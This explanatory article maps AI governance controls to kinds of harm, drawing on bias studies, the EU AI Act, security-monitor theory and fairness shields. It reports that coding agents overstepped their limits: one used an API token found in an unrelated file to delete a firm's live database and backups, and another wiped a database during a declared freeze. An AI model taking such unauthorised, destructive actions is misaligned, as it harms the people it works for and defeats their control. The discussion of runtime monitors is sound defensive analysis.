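# Matching AI governance controls to kinds of harm

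## The five kinds of control and what each acts on

AI governance is the set of rules, checks and technical limits that organisations and lawmakers place on AI systems to keep them from doing damage. Most of these measures fall into five kinds of control: data governance, bias testing, auditing, human review and runtime control. A control is a measure people take to prevent, detect or correct a harm, which is damage that an AI system causes or helps cause to a person, a group, an organisation or society. The five kinds do different jobs, so success at one gives little assurance about the others. For example, a hiring tool can pass every security check and still reject one group of applicants more often than another, and an agent (an AI system that carries out actions by itself) can delete a company's database even though it passed a bias test.

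The hiring problem can be measured. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told fourteen large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to act as a hiring manager. They gave each model pairs of fictitious candidates for real US job postings. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model decided whether to offer each candidate a phone screen.

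GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs it picked the White-coded name 953 times and the Black-coded name 443 times, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in the callback rate. This is an aggregate harm, which shows only when somebody compares many cases. No data leaked and nobody broke in, and a recruiter reading one rejection would have had no reason to object to it. The thirteen newer models had either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-coded names. A company that replaced one model with another could therefore reverse the direction of its bias without a security check detecting the change.

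The database case is real, though most of the detail comes from the founder of the firm involved, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the firm's live database and its backups with one call to the cloud provider, Railway. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a test version where mistakes should do no damage. When it ran into a credential problem, it found an API token (a digital key that lets one piece of software operate another) in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage that belonged to the live system. Railway's setup required no confirmation. According to Techzine, the token had broad permissions even though its purpose was limited.

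Railway later said it had restored the data, but in the meantime customers had arrived to collect rental cars for which the companies could find no record. A bias test would have been useless, because the harm came from a single action that took nine seconds, and there were no groups to compare.

### Three kinds of system

The two cases involve different kinds of system, and a third kind falls between them. A scoring model takes information about a person and returns a number, a rank or a yes-or-no answer. Banks use these models in credit decisions, and employers use them to sort CVs. A chatbot produces text or images in response to a request, and a person decides what to do with the result. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions using tools such as databases, email or code.

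An agent's execution path is the sequence of steps it takes in one run. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper without experiments, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) stress that this path is not fixed in advance. The language model picks each step as it goes, so the same agent may take a different path each time it does the same task. They have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. Testers can give a scoring model the same application twice and compare the answers, but an agent has no single behaviour for them to verify.

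These are kinds of use more than kinds of technology. Gao and colleagues turned general-purpose language models into scoring models with a two-message prompt, and Cursor made an agent by giving a similar model tools and access to files. The developer is the organisation that builds a system, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use. It matters which of them did the testing, because a developer's tests of a chatbot may have little bearing on the hiring screener or coding agent that a deployer makes from the same model.

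### The five controls

Data governance is the set of rules and checks on which data a developer uses to build a system, which data the system may read, and how people label, keep and delete those data. A bias test statistically compares a system's results or errors across groups of people, as in the paired-résumé experiment. An audit is a structured examination of a system or its operator against stated criteria by someone other than the system's builders. In human review, a person checks a decision or output before it takes effect, or on appeal. Runtime control is an automatic mechanism that allows, blocks, delays, changes or escalates an output or action while the system runs.

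| Control | What it acts on | When it acts | Who usually runs it | Can it stop a harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Training data, labels, and the records a system may read | Before and during training, and again whenever the system gets access to new data | The developer for training data, the deployer for its own records | Yes, for harms that depend on data the system never receives |
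| Bias test | Results or errors over many cases, group by group | Before release, and after changes to the model or its use | The developer, the deployer or a hired tester | No. It reveals a gap, which somebody must then act on |
| Audit | The system, its records and the organisation around it | At set points, before or after release | A separate internal team, an outside firm or a regulator | No. It reveals faults, and a regulator or client may then force a change |
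| Human review | One decision or output at a time | Before the decision takes effect, or on appeal | The deployer's staff | Yes, if the review comes first. On appeal it can only correct |
| Runtime control | One output or action, sometimes with the steps before it | At the moment of the output or action | The deployer, or the supplier of the platform | Yes, for whatever its rules cover |

The last column is easy to misread. When a company refuses to release a hiring tool until it passes a bias test, the refusal prevents harm, though the test may seem to. If the company runs the same test and releases the tool regardless of the result, applicants are no better off. A bias test can show unequal selection rates because it covers thousands of cases, but it can't halt any of them. Human review and runtime control can halt a case, but they mostly deal with one at a time, which is too few to show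 unequal rates.

Permissions can belong to data governance or to runtime control. A limit on which records a system may read is part of data governance, even if software enforces it at the moment of the query. A limit on what the system may do, such as delete or send, is runtime control, which is the kind PocketOS needed.

Human review and runtime control are also easy to confuse, because both can be applied to an output before it is sent. If a chatbot drafts replies to customers, an employee who reads each draft and decides whether to send it is doing human review, while software that scans the same draft and blocks it if it contains a social security number is a runtime control.

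Many systems combine runtime control with human review. For example, a runtime control might pause an agent before any deletion so that a human reviewer can decide whether to approve it. Published accounts often treat one as part of the other. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on agents that act in the physical world, lists human approval and override among the jobs of a runtime governance layer, along with monitoring, interruption and rollback. Kaptein and colleagues go further and treat human approval as a step that a governance mechanism can call for, not as a mechanism in its own right. On this view, the main task is deciding when to ask for approval and what to show the reviewer.

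That description fits agents fairly well, but less well where a caseworker reviews every refusal of a benefit and no automatic mechanism chooses the cases. Filters and human review also fail for different reasons, which is the practical argument for treating them as separate controls. A filter applies its rule to every output but catches only what the rule describes. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, a content filter finds the social security number in an email but cannot tell that the agent read confidential deal data a few steps earlier. A reviewer with the full history might notice that, but one with a long queue and little time might approve everything.

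Written instructions to a system are weaker than either. PocketOS's founder said that his firm had put explicit safety rules in its project configuration. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. The instructions failed in both cases. Kaptein and colleagues explain that an instruction in a prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but has no mechanism to prevent it once the model selects it. Such an instruction becomes a runtime control only when something enforces it.

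### Why people lump the controls together

Some of the confusion comes from terminology. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires "bias audits" of automated hiring tools, a term that combines two of the five controls. Gao and colleagues also call their experiment an audit, following labour economists' usage, although it compares groups and does not examine an organisation.

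*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, December 2025), an evidence scan from MIT FutureTech and its partners, is the largest recent catalogue of AI controls. The team extracted 831 distinct mitigations, meaning actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk, from thirteen widely discussed frameworks from 2023 to 2025. These included guidance from the US standards institute NIST and a draft EU code of practice. The team sorted 815 of the mitigations into four categories and 23 subcategories. The other sixteen, mostly general advice such as "avoiding hype", did not fit any category.

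| Category | Mitigations | Largest subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing (127), data governance (57), post-deployment monitoring (50) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management (125), board structure and oversight (35) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Risk disclosure (44), system documentation (37) |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model safety engineering (38), model and infrastructure security (32) |

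Of the five controls, only data governance has a subcategory to itself. Testing and auditing share one. Human review has none, but human oversight appears in the definition of a whole category, and appeals fall under user rights and recourse, which has 19 entries. Runtime control is split between content safety controls, which include filters, and model safety engineering, which includes limits on a model's behaviour. Post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting and analysing evidence about a system after release, has its own place, though it is more a source of evidence for the five controls than a sixth control.

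Saeri and colleagues tried to group the mitigations in their scan by the risk each one addresses, but settled on a mixture of the stage in a system's life and whether the measure is technical or human, because that arrangement accommodated the most entries. It is a sensible way to file 831 items, but someone who starts from a harm cannot use it to look up the remedy. Saeri and colleagues also point out that many entries do not specify which risk they address, so those entries would not help in any case.

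Taken as a whole, the frameworks link mitigations to risks better than that suggests. Seven of the thirteen do so explicitly and two implicitly, and the four that draw no link supply only 71 of the 831 entries. The larger weakness for a deployer is that the frameworks mostly cover the most capable general-purpose models, with less on particular uses such as hiring, and that the scan records proposed mitigations without assessing whether they work.

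Listing different kinds of control together causes no problems when the harm is already specified. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the EU's AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, bans systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Its preamble lists data cleaning, refusal training, runtime guardrails, content filters and abuse detection in a single sentence as possible safeguards. These safeguards act at different points, but they all address the same harm. Such a list becomes a problem when an organisation adopts it without specifying the harm it was meant to address.

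### The EU AI Act's risk levels and dates

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, which the European Commission sets out with examples. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on the sexual images just described and on child sexual abuse material, applies from 2 December 2026. High-risk uses such as CV sorting, credit scoring and exam marking are legal but bring duties on risk assessment, data quality, logging, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The third level covers chatbots and generated content, where people must be told that they are dealing with AI. The Commission calls this level "transparency risk", while the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* calls it "limited risk". Other uses, such as spam filters, face no new rules. General-purpose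 models have had separate rules since August 2025. Most of the Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. The Omnibus gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons. Sources that still give August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, including Kaptein and colleagues, are out of date. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

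A deployer cannot tell from a system's risk level which control to use. The level depends on the system's purpose, and a high-risk CV sorter is subject to duties that involve several of the five controls, whichever harm is likely. A coding agent with access to a production database matches none of the European Commission's examples of high-risk use, so a firm in PocketOS's position would have to choose its controls based on the harm itself.

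## How to describe a harm so that a control can be chosen

Labels such as "bias" or "data loss" are too vague to choose a control by. A usable description says what happens and to whom, and then answers five questions:

1. Where does the cause lie: in the data, the model, the setting, the user or the purpose?
2. Does the harm show in one case, or only across many?
3. Can a person or a program detect it in time to stop it?
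4. Is the rule against it crisp, or does it take judgement to apply?
5. Can anyone undo the effect?

The order saves work, because an early answer can rule out a kind of control before anyone looks at its details.

The cause of a harm determines where to fix it. The racial gap that Gao and colleagues measured varied by model, so its cause was either the model or the data behind it. At PocketOS the cause was largely the setting, in which the agent could reach a powerful token. When someone asks a chatbot for a convincing fake invoice and then sends it, the cause is the user. When a system is used to make sexual images of people who never consented, the purpose itself is harmful, and a more accurate system does more damage.

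Many harms have several causes. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that harm can arise from the interaction of a model, its deployment and its context even when no single part is defective. The argument is conceptual and borrows from research on why students drop out of university, so it shows that such harms are possible but not how common they are. The PocketOS case fits the argument well. A useful description of a harm lists every cause and marks the ones that the organisation can change. PocketOS could not retrain the model, but it could have stored the token elsewhere.

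A single message can reveal a leaked customer record, but unequal selection rates can be seen only across many decisions. Whether a harm is visible in a single case also depends partly on the rule. If an agent may spend up to €1,000 without approval, one payment of €9,000 clearly breaks the rule, but ten payments of €900 to the same supplier look harmless until somebody adds them up.

Detecting a harm in time requires a point after the system chooses an action but before the action reaches anyone. A payment has such a point because it requires a call to the bank. An answer that appears on a customer's screen word by word has almost none, unless the deployer holds the text back until a check is complete.

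As a rough test, a rule is crisp if two competent people with the same records would always agree on whether it was followed. They would agree for "no payment to a supplier who is not on the list", but not for "treat applicants fairly". An organisation can replace a vague rule with a crisp one, such as a limit on the gap between two groups' selection rates. It then has to use judgement once, to choose the limit, and accept that the rule may miss some of what people meant by fairness.

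Even when an effect can be undone, the time before the repair matters. Railway restored PocketOS's data, but too late for the customers who had already come for their cars. Repair also depends on somebody noticing the harm, and a rejected applicant who never learns why has little reason to appeal.

### What a monitor can enforce

The split between harms that show in one case and harms that show only across many has a counterpart in computer security theory. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a mechanism can enforce if it can only follow a program's steps and halt the program before a step that would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about future steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances.

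Schneider showed that a rule must meet three conditions before any monitor of this kind can enforce it:

- It must be possible to judge each run of the program by itself, without reference to other runs.
- Once a stretch of a run has broken the rule, no later step can put it right.
- Every violation must show after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists use the term "safety property" for a rule that meets all three conditions. Such a rule requires that some specified bad thing never happens. "Nobody opens this file without permission" is a safety property because the violation is complete at the moment of the attempt. "Everyone who asks for the file eventually gets it" is not, because access might still come at the next step, however long a person has waited.

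Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A monitor can enforce it with a two-state automaton, a device that remembers only which of two situations it is in:

| Current state | Next step reads a file | Next step sends a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet (start) | Allow, and switch to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Halt the program | Allow |

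Suppose a program sends a message, reads a file, does a calculation and then tries to send another message. The monitor allows the first message. Reading the file changes the monitor's state, the calculation doesn't, and the monitor halts the program before it sends the second message. It does this even if the two messages are identical, because its decision depends on what the program did between them. The content filter in Kaptein and colleagues' example of the confidential deal data lacked this memory.

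Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the automaton's definition of "send" has to cover them all. For an AI agent, these might include a calendar invitation, a web form or a comment in a shared document. The program must also have no way to alter the monitor's record of its state.

### Why leaks of information fall outside the class

A better rule would stop only the messages that give away the contents of the file. No monitor of this kind can enforce exactly that rule, because whether a message gives something away depends on what the program would have sent if the file had been different.

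Suppose an agent can read a file that says whether a merger is going ahead, and it emails an outsider to propose a meeting on Thursday or Friday. If it always proposes Thursday when the merger is on and Friday when it is off, anyone who knows the pattern can learn the secret from the email. If it picks the day at random, the email reveals nothing about the merger. When the merger is on and the agent proposes Thursday, the run has the same steps whether the agent is following the pattern or picking at random, so a monitor that follows only this run cannot distinguish the two.

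Halting runs can even create a leak. Suppose a monitor watches the agent that picks the day at random, and halts it whenever the merger is on and it picks Friday, or the merger is off and it picks Thursday. Each surviving run is one the harmless agent could have produced, but the day now reveals whether the merger is on. This cannot happen with a safety property, because removing runs never makes a compliant system non-compliant.

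Schneider notes that, in practice, monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule instead of the actual ban on leaks. For example, a monitor might block every message a program tries to send after reading a file. This also blocks messages that leak nothing, and a customer-service agent under this rule could never read a customer's record and then reply.

Meeting the three conditions does not guarantee that a monitor can enforce a rule. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can stop from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time. A monitor can enforce "no login within three minutes of a failed attempt" by blocking the login. It cannot enforce "deliver within three minutes of a request", because it cannot stop the three minutes from passing. Likewise, software can hold a payment until a reviewer approves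 it, but it cannot make the reviewer answer within an hour.

### What this implies for unequal selection rates

Schneider does not discuss hiring, so this is an inference from his result, treating the assessment of one applicant as a run. Two employers might reject the same person through exactly the same steps, even though one has equal selection rates across groups and the other has a large gap. A monitor that receives only this assessment has the same record in both cases, so it cannot halt one and allow the other. A control that handles applicants one at a time therefore cannot enforce equal selection rates.

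Selection rates are only partly like information leaks. They depend on decisions about other people that did happen, which a monitor with a memory could have counted, whereas a leak depends on runs that might have happened, which nobody can record. An obvious reply is to treat the whole sequence of decisions as the run.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, divide this approach into monitoring, which measures fairness while the system operates, and enforcement, which changes its decisions. A running count for each group gives the exact gap so far, but estimating the system's underlying tendency takes much more data. If a system's acceptance rate is fixed, the rate observed after t decisions lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2t) of the true rate with a probability of at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this margin is about 13.6 percentage points after 100 decisions and 4.3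 points after 1,000. Guaranteeing a margin of one point takes more than 18,000 decisions. An employer with a few hundred applicants a year therefore could not reliably detect a gap of about two points, like GPT-3.5-turbo's, from its own records.

The formula also assumes that the system does not change, an assumption that fails once a developer retrains the model. Cano and colleagues point out that no monitor can handle every kind of change. For example, if a system rejects everyone up to an unknown date and accepts everyone afterwards, nobody can predict the long-run rate from the rejections.

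### Fairness shields

Fairness can be enforced as well as measured. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) puts a small program, the shield, between a classifier and the final decision. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the classifier's recommendation and the cost of overriding it. It can then accept someone the classifier would reject, or the reverse.

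The shield's task is to keep the gap between two groups' acceptance rates under a bound, written κ (kappa), at the end of a fixed number of decisions. If k of the n applicants in each group succeed, the requirement is:

|k_A / n_A − k_B / n_B| ≤ κ

This limits the difference between the rates, whereas an impact ratio divides one by the other.

Suppose a firm will make ten decisions and sets κ, the largest allowed gap between the two groups' acceptance rates, at 0.25. After nine decisions, it has accepted three of five applicants from group A and one of four from group B. The tenth applicant belongs to group B, and the classifier recommends rejection. Rejection would leave acceptance rates of 0.6 for group A and 0.2 for group B, a gap of 0.4. Acceptance would raise group B's rate to 0.4 and reduce the gap to 0.2, which is within the limit, so the shield overrides the classifier and accepts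 the applicant.

If the firm had accepted none of the first four applicants from group B, neither answer would have met the bound, since even acceptance would have left rates of 0.6 and 0.2. The shield therefore has to plan ahead, which it does by working backwards from the end. It gives a cost of zero to every final tally within the bound and an infinite cost to every tally outside it. For each earlier tally it then calculates the lowest expected cost from that point on:

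v(now) = Σ p(x) · min{ v(after following), c + v(after overriding) }

Here x is a possible next applicant paired with the classifier's recommendation, p(x) is the probability of that pair, and c is the penalty for an override. Any choice that could lead to an unavoidable breach has an infinite penalty, so the shield never makes it. The calculation needs only the running counts, not the order of the decisions, and took about a second for 100 decisions.

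The guarantee covers every run at the chosen horizon, not just the average over many runs. It holds even if the firm has misjudged the probabilities, although the shield may then override more than necessary. In simulations on four standard datasets, covering income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing, classifiers broke the bound in 44% of cases without a shield and in none with one.

The shields usually reduced accuracy only slightly. With κ at 0.1, the loss ranged from nothing to 8.7 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the classifier. The loss was far larger for equal opportunity, a different measure of fairness that compares acceptance rates only among people who deserved acceptance, such as borrowers who would repay. On the German credit data, shields for that measure reduced accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. They also require information after each decision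 about whether the person deserved acceptance, and an employer rarely finds that out about someone it rejected.

The order in which people apply can also force strange decisions. Suppose the firm with ten decisions sees nine applicants from group A, then one from group B. Group B's acceptance rate can only be 0 or 1, so to be sure of meeting the bound, the shield must already have accepted at most two or at least seven of the group A applicants. It must then reject the tenth applicant in the first case and accept them in the second, whatever their qualifications. Cano and colleagues describe the same problem and expect such lopsided sequences to be rare in most uses.

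A firm that hires continuously has no final decision, so it might run the same shield afresh every 100 decisions. That is not always enough. With κ at 0.1, each of these two periods meets the bound, but together they miss it by a wide margin:

| Period | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 decisions | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 8.9 points |
| Second 100 decisions | 89 of 90 (98.9%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 8.9 points |
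| Both together | 90 of 100 (90%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 80 points |

The figures come from a family of counterexamples in the paper. Most of group B applied when the firm was accepting almost nobody, and most of group A applied when it was accepting almost everybody.

A dynamic shield avoids this by recalculating at the start of each period, using the whole history. It kept the acceptance gap within the bound in every simulated run of ten periods, while a shield that started afresh each period did so in about 96% of runs. The dynamic shield's guarantee holds only if enough people from each group have applied.

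Recalculation also lets a group that has fallen behind catch up. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that presents these shields, gives an example in which the acceptance rates after 1,000 decisions are 0.5 for group A and 0.35 for group B. A dynamic shield could then allow rates of 0.5 and 0.72 in the next period. A shield that ignored the history would not. If each group supplied half the applicants in both periods, group B's overall rate would be about 0.54. The totals would be nearly equal, but the benefit would go to later applicants from group B, and the people whom the firm wrongly rejected in the first period would still have no job.

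### Energy shields

A simple shield does nothing until the next decision would cross the bound, and then always overrides it. The shields in *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, May 2026) instead override decisions with a probability that rises as the tally moves away from the target.

The basic example tracks a single acceptance rate, with a target of 0.5 and a tolerated range of 0.4 to 0.6. After 40 acceptances in 100 decisions, one more rejection would bring the rate to 40/101, just under 0.4, so a simple shield would turn it into an acceptance. After 45 acceptances in 100, the same shield would let the rejection stand. One of the energy functions in the simulations sets the chance of an override at 1 − e^(−128(m − 0.5)²), where m is the current rate. The chance is about 27% when the rate is 0.45 and 72% when it is 0.40.

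The method sets two targets for the rate. The running target is the range that people will tolerate along the way, and the limit target is where the rate should eventually settle. After a burn-in period, the rate stays within the running target with high probability, and in the long run it converges on the limit target. Cano and colleagues say no earlier shield offered both guarantees.

The general formula behind the short-term guarantee is weak when there are few decisions. With a margin of 0.1 on either side of the target, it gives no useful limit on the chance of being outside the range after 1,000 decisions, and a limit of about 9% after 10,000. The method therefore calculates the probability exactly for the early decisions and uses the formula only for later ones.

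The main results assume a known and constant acceptance rate. If the rate is constant but unknown, the shield can estimate it while running and still converge. If the rate keeps changing in unknown ways, a strong enough shield can keep the long-run average within a range but cannot bring it to a chosen point. For a single rate, if a classifier accepts 65% of people and the target is 50%, the shield overrides about 15% of decisions in the long run.

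The method also works for the gap between two groups. Across 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and classifier, the average gap after 500 decisions was 2.6 points with energy shields (about 25 overrides), 3.6 with the shield that starts afresh each period (about 24) and 7.2 with the dynamic shield (about 6). These results are not fully comparable, because the energy shields had a long-run target of 7.5 points while the older shields only had to stay within 15. The dynamic shield met that looser limit with about a quarter as many overrides as either of the others.

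These results show that a runtime control can limit unequal selection rates. They are consistent with Schneider, because the rule now concerns one long run that contains everyone's cases, and the shield can check it at a known point. But the evidence comes from simulations, and a shield has to use each applicant's group in the decision, which discrimination law may restrict. Somebody also has to choose the groups, the measure of fairness, the bound and the period.

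### Koch's rubric and control tuple

The need for those choices is one reason why Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, would keep most fairness requirements out of runtime control. Koch starts from broad governance standards, such as those of the international standards body ISO, and asks which of their aims an organisation should turn into automatic checks on an agent. His rubric has six criteria:

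| Criterion | Favours runtime control | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | Prevention has to come before the action | People can mostly judge the harm afterwards |
| Observability | Software can read the relevant facts before the action | Important facts are missing or emerge later |
| Determinacy of the rule | The rule is crisp | The rule needs interpretation or balancing |
| Judgement | Little social or ethical judgement | Human judgement is central |
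| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Someone can correct the action later |
| Evidence | Logs show clearly what the control did | The evidence is ambiguous |

The rubric covers the questions about timing, judgement and repair. It leaves out where the cause lies and whether the harm is visible in a single case, so it works best after somebody has answered those questions. It also has no weights, and two people could score the same harm differently. Koch makes clear that the paper is a proposal, and it contains no empirical test of whether the method leads to better choices.

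Koch also asks for each control in the form of a tuple, a fixed list of seven items. An organisation that cannot fill in an item has found a gap in its plan. Here is how the list might look for two of the harms scored below:

| Item | Unauthorised payment | Leaked customer record |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The accounts agent | The customer-service chatbot |
| Type of action | Make a payment | Send a reply |
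| What needs protection | The company's bank account | Customer records |
| Condition | Supplier on the approved list, and the day's total under €1,000 | The record belongs to the verified recipient |
| Decision | Allow, deny or send to a person | Allow or deny |
| Evidence | Log entry with payee, amount and rule applied | Log entry with record and recipient |
| Owner | Head of finance | Head of customer service |

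The owner is easy to leave out. Without one, nobody has the job of updating the supplier list or reading the log.

### Four harms compared

Koch does not score these four harms. The last column applies his rubric to them, and the other columns answer the five questions.

| Harm | Likely cause | One case or many | Detectable in time? | Rule | Can anyone undo it? | Fit for runtime control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
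| Unauthorised payment | Setting, sometimes user | One, or several small ones | Yes, at the call to the bank | Crisp | Sometimes | High |
| Leaked customer record | Setting | One | Yes for exact data, often not for hints | Crisp for exact data | No | High for exact data, low for hints |
| Invented legal citation | Model, then the user who relies on it | One | Yes, before filing | Crisp on whether the case exists | Easily before filing, less so after | High for existence, low for relevance |
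| Unequal hiring rates | Model, data or setting | Many | Only through a running count | Judgement, until somebody sets a bound | Rarely for the people rejected | Low |

The payment is the easiest of the four, because every relevant fact is available before the money moves. The daily total matters as much as the supplier list, because without it the agent could still make ten payments of €900 that each pass the check. Keeping a running total adds little to the monitor's memory and lets it detect, within a single run, a harm spread over several payments.

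A precise rule can tie each customer record to its owner, so that the chatbot can read a record and then reply to the customer it describes. This is less strict than banning all messages after a file read, and it stops a reply that contains someone else's address. It does not stop a reply that only hints at the address, and no monitor can exactly rule out that kind of leak. Limiting which records the chatbot can read is safer.

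Only part of the work of checking citations requires expert judgement. Suppose a chatbot drafts a legal brief and cites a case that does not exist. Software can look up each citation in a database of judgments and hold the draft if it finds no match. If the case exists but does not support the argument, the lookup will miss the error, and a lawyer has to read the judgment to find it. The deployer therefore needs both controls and should not count the lookup as a substitute for the lawyer's reading.

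Unequal hiring rates score low mainly because "fair" is open to interpretation. Koch gives the same rating to a requirement that a purchasing agent rank suppliers fairly. The rating would rise if an employer specified the groups to compare, the allowed difference in their hiring rates and the period to measure, because the rule would then be precise enough for a shield. But an employer that makes forty decisions a year would have too few cases to estimate the difference meaningfully. It would learn more by testing the model on thousands of fictitious applications before using it on real ones.

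## Data governance and the harms that enter through data

Data governance acts earlier than the other controls, and it prevents a harm only if the harm depends on data that somebody can withhold, correct or delete. A developer can carry out all six steps of the procedure, but a deployer that buys a finished model directly controls only the last two.

| Step | Harm it addresses | What a deployer can do about a bought model |
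|---|---|---|
| Record where the data came from and on what right | Unlawful use of data, and private text that the model memorises | Ask for the developer's records |
| Check coverage of the people affected | Poor performance for under-represented groups | Test the model on people like its own users |
| Examine the labels | Decisions that aim at the wrong thing | Ask what the labels measure |
| Remove unlawful or dangerous material | Abuse images in training sets, hazardous knowledge | Choose a model with documented filtering |
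| Set retention periods | Leaks of data that nobody needs any more | Delete its own records and logs on schedule |
| Limit what the running system may read | Disclosure through retrieval | Set the permissions itself |

The developer's answers may lack detail. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how well the filtering had worked.

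### Origin, coverage and labels

For each dataset, the developer should record the source, the date, the legal basis for using it, the purpose it was first collected for, and every later change. This record, called the data's provenance, matters for privacy because language models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it to strangers, including phone numbers or medical details. A developer that knows which sources hold personal records can leave them out. It can also remove duplicates, since models memorise repeated passages more readily.

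The next check is whether the data cover the people the system will affect. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026), in *ECHO*, use the term "representation bias" for data that fail to capture a population's diversity. One result is quality-of-service harm, in which a system works worse for some groups. Overall accuracy can hide this harm. If a diagnostic tool is right for 96% of patients in a group that makes up 90% of the test data, and for 70% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 93.4%.

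The number of patients from a group matters as well as the group's share of the data. The 95% margin of error around a group's error rate can be as large as 14 percentage points either way with 50 test patients from that group, and about four points with 500. The standard approximation used here gives narrower margins than the stricter formula for acceptance rates.

More data won't help if the data records unfair decisions. If a company rarely promoted women, a model trained on its personnel files can favor men even when the files are accurate. Tantalaki and colleagues point out that re-sampling or re-weighting data may reduce some forms of bias but cannot guarantee a harmless outcome, because harm also depends on who uses the system and where.

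Labels are the answers that a model learns to predict, and they often stand in for something harder to measure. An employer may want people who will do the job well, but its files contain only managers' ratings. If managers rated one group more harshly for the same work, the model learns to do the same. The developer can have a second set of raters check a sample, then compare the disagreements by group. This catches inconsistent labels, but not labels that measure the wrong thing, such as the past costs that a US health-care algorithm used as a stand-in for medical need.

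### Why deleting a protected attribute leaves its proxies

Deleting a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, may not make unfair data fair, because other fields can reveal it. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the names on the résumés signaled race, so no separate field was needed.

Suppose a lender deletes ethnicity from its records but keeps the postcode. District X is home to 20% of group A's applicants and 80% of group B's. The model approves 30% of applicants from district X and 70% of those from elsewhere, whatever their group. The approval rates are then:

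- Group A: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62%
- Group B: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%

The gap is 24 points, although the model never received anyone's ethnicity. The postcode is a proxy, meaning permitted information that partly reveals forbidden information. The lender could delete the postcode too, but the applicant's school or first language may reveal much the same thing, and some proxies also contain information the lender legitimately needs. Deleting ethnicity has also made the problem harder to find, because the lender can no longer calculate the two rates.

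### Article 10 and the use of sensitive data

The EU AI Act makes most of these checks compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to manage the origin, preparation and labelling of its training, validation and test data. The provider must look for and act against biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must identify gaps in the data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the setting where people will use the system.

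The European Union's Omnibus postponed these requirements along with the other high-risk duties but did not remove them. For a system developed without training a model, they apply only to the test data.

Privacy law can make it difficult to test for bias. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company can compare men and women under the ordinary rules, but comparing ethnic groups is much harder. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception, but only for providers of high-risk systems.

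The Omnibus deleted that paragraph and put a broader exception in a new Article 4a. Deployers of high-risk systems can now use it, as can providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It already applies, so providers can test for bias before the high-risk duties begin. It creates no duty to test, and anyone who relies on it must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
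- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

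The use must also be "strictly necessary". According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed only that the use be necessary, and the Council and Parliament both raised the standard. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies had recommended strict necessity in January 2026.

The Omnibus eases the conflict but does not end it. Paired tests with fictitious applicants do not require data on any real person's ethnicity, so an employer may have to explain why such a test is not enough before it collects that data. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could make it difficult to give the data to an outside auditor. It is also unclear whether the exception covers a fairness shield, which would need to know every applicant's group for as long as it runs.

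### The abuse images in LAION-5B

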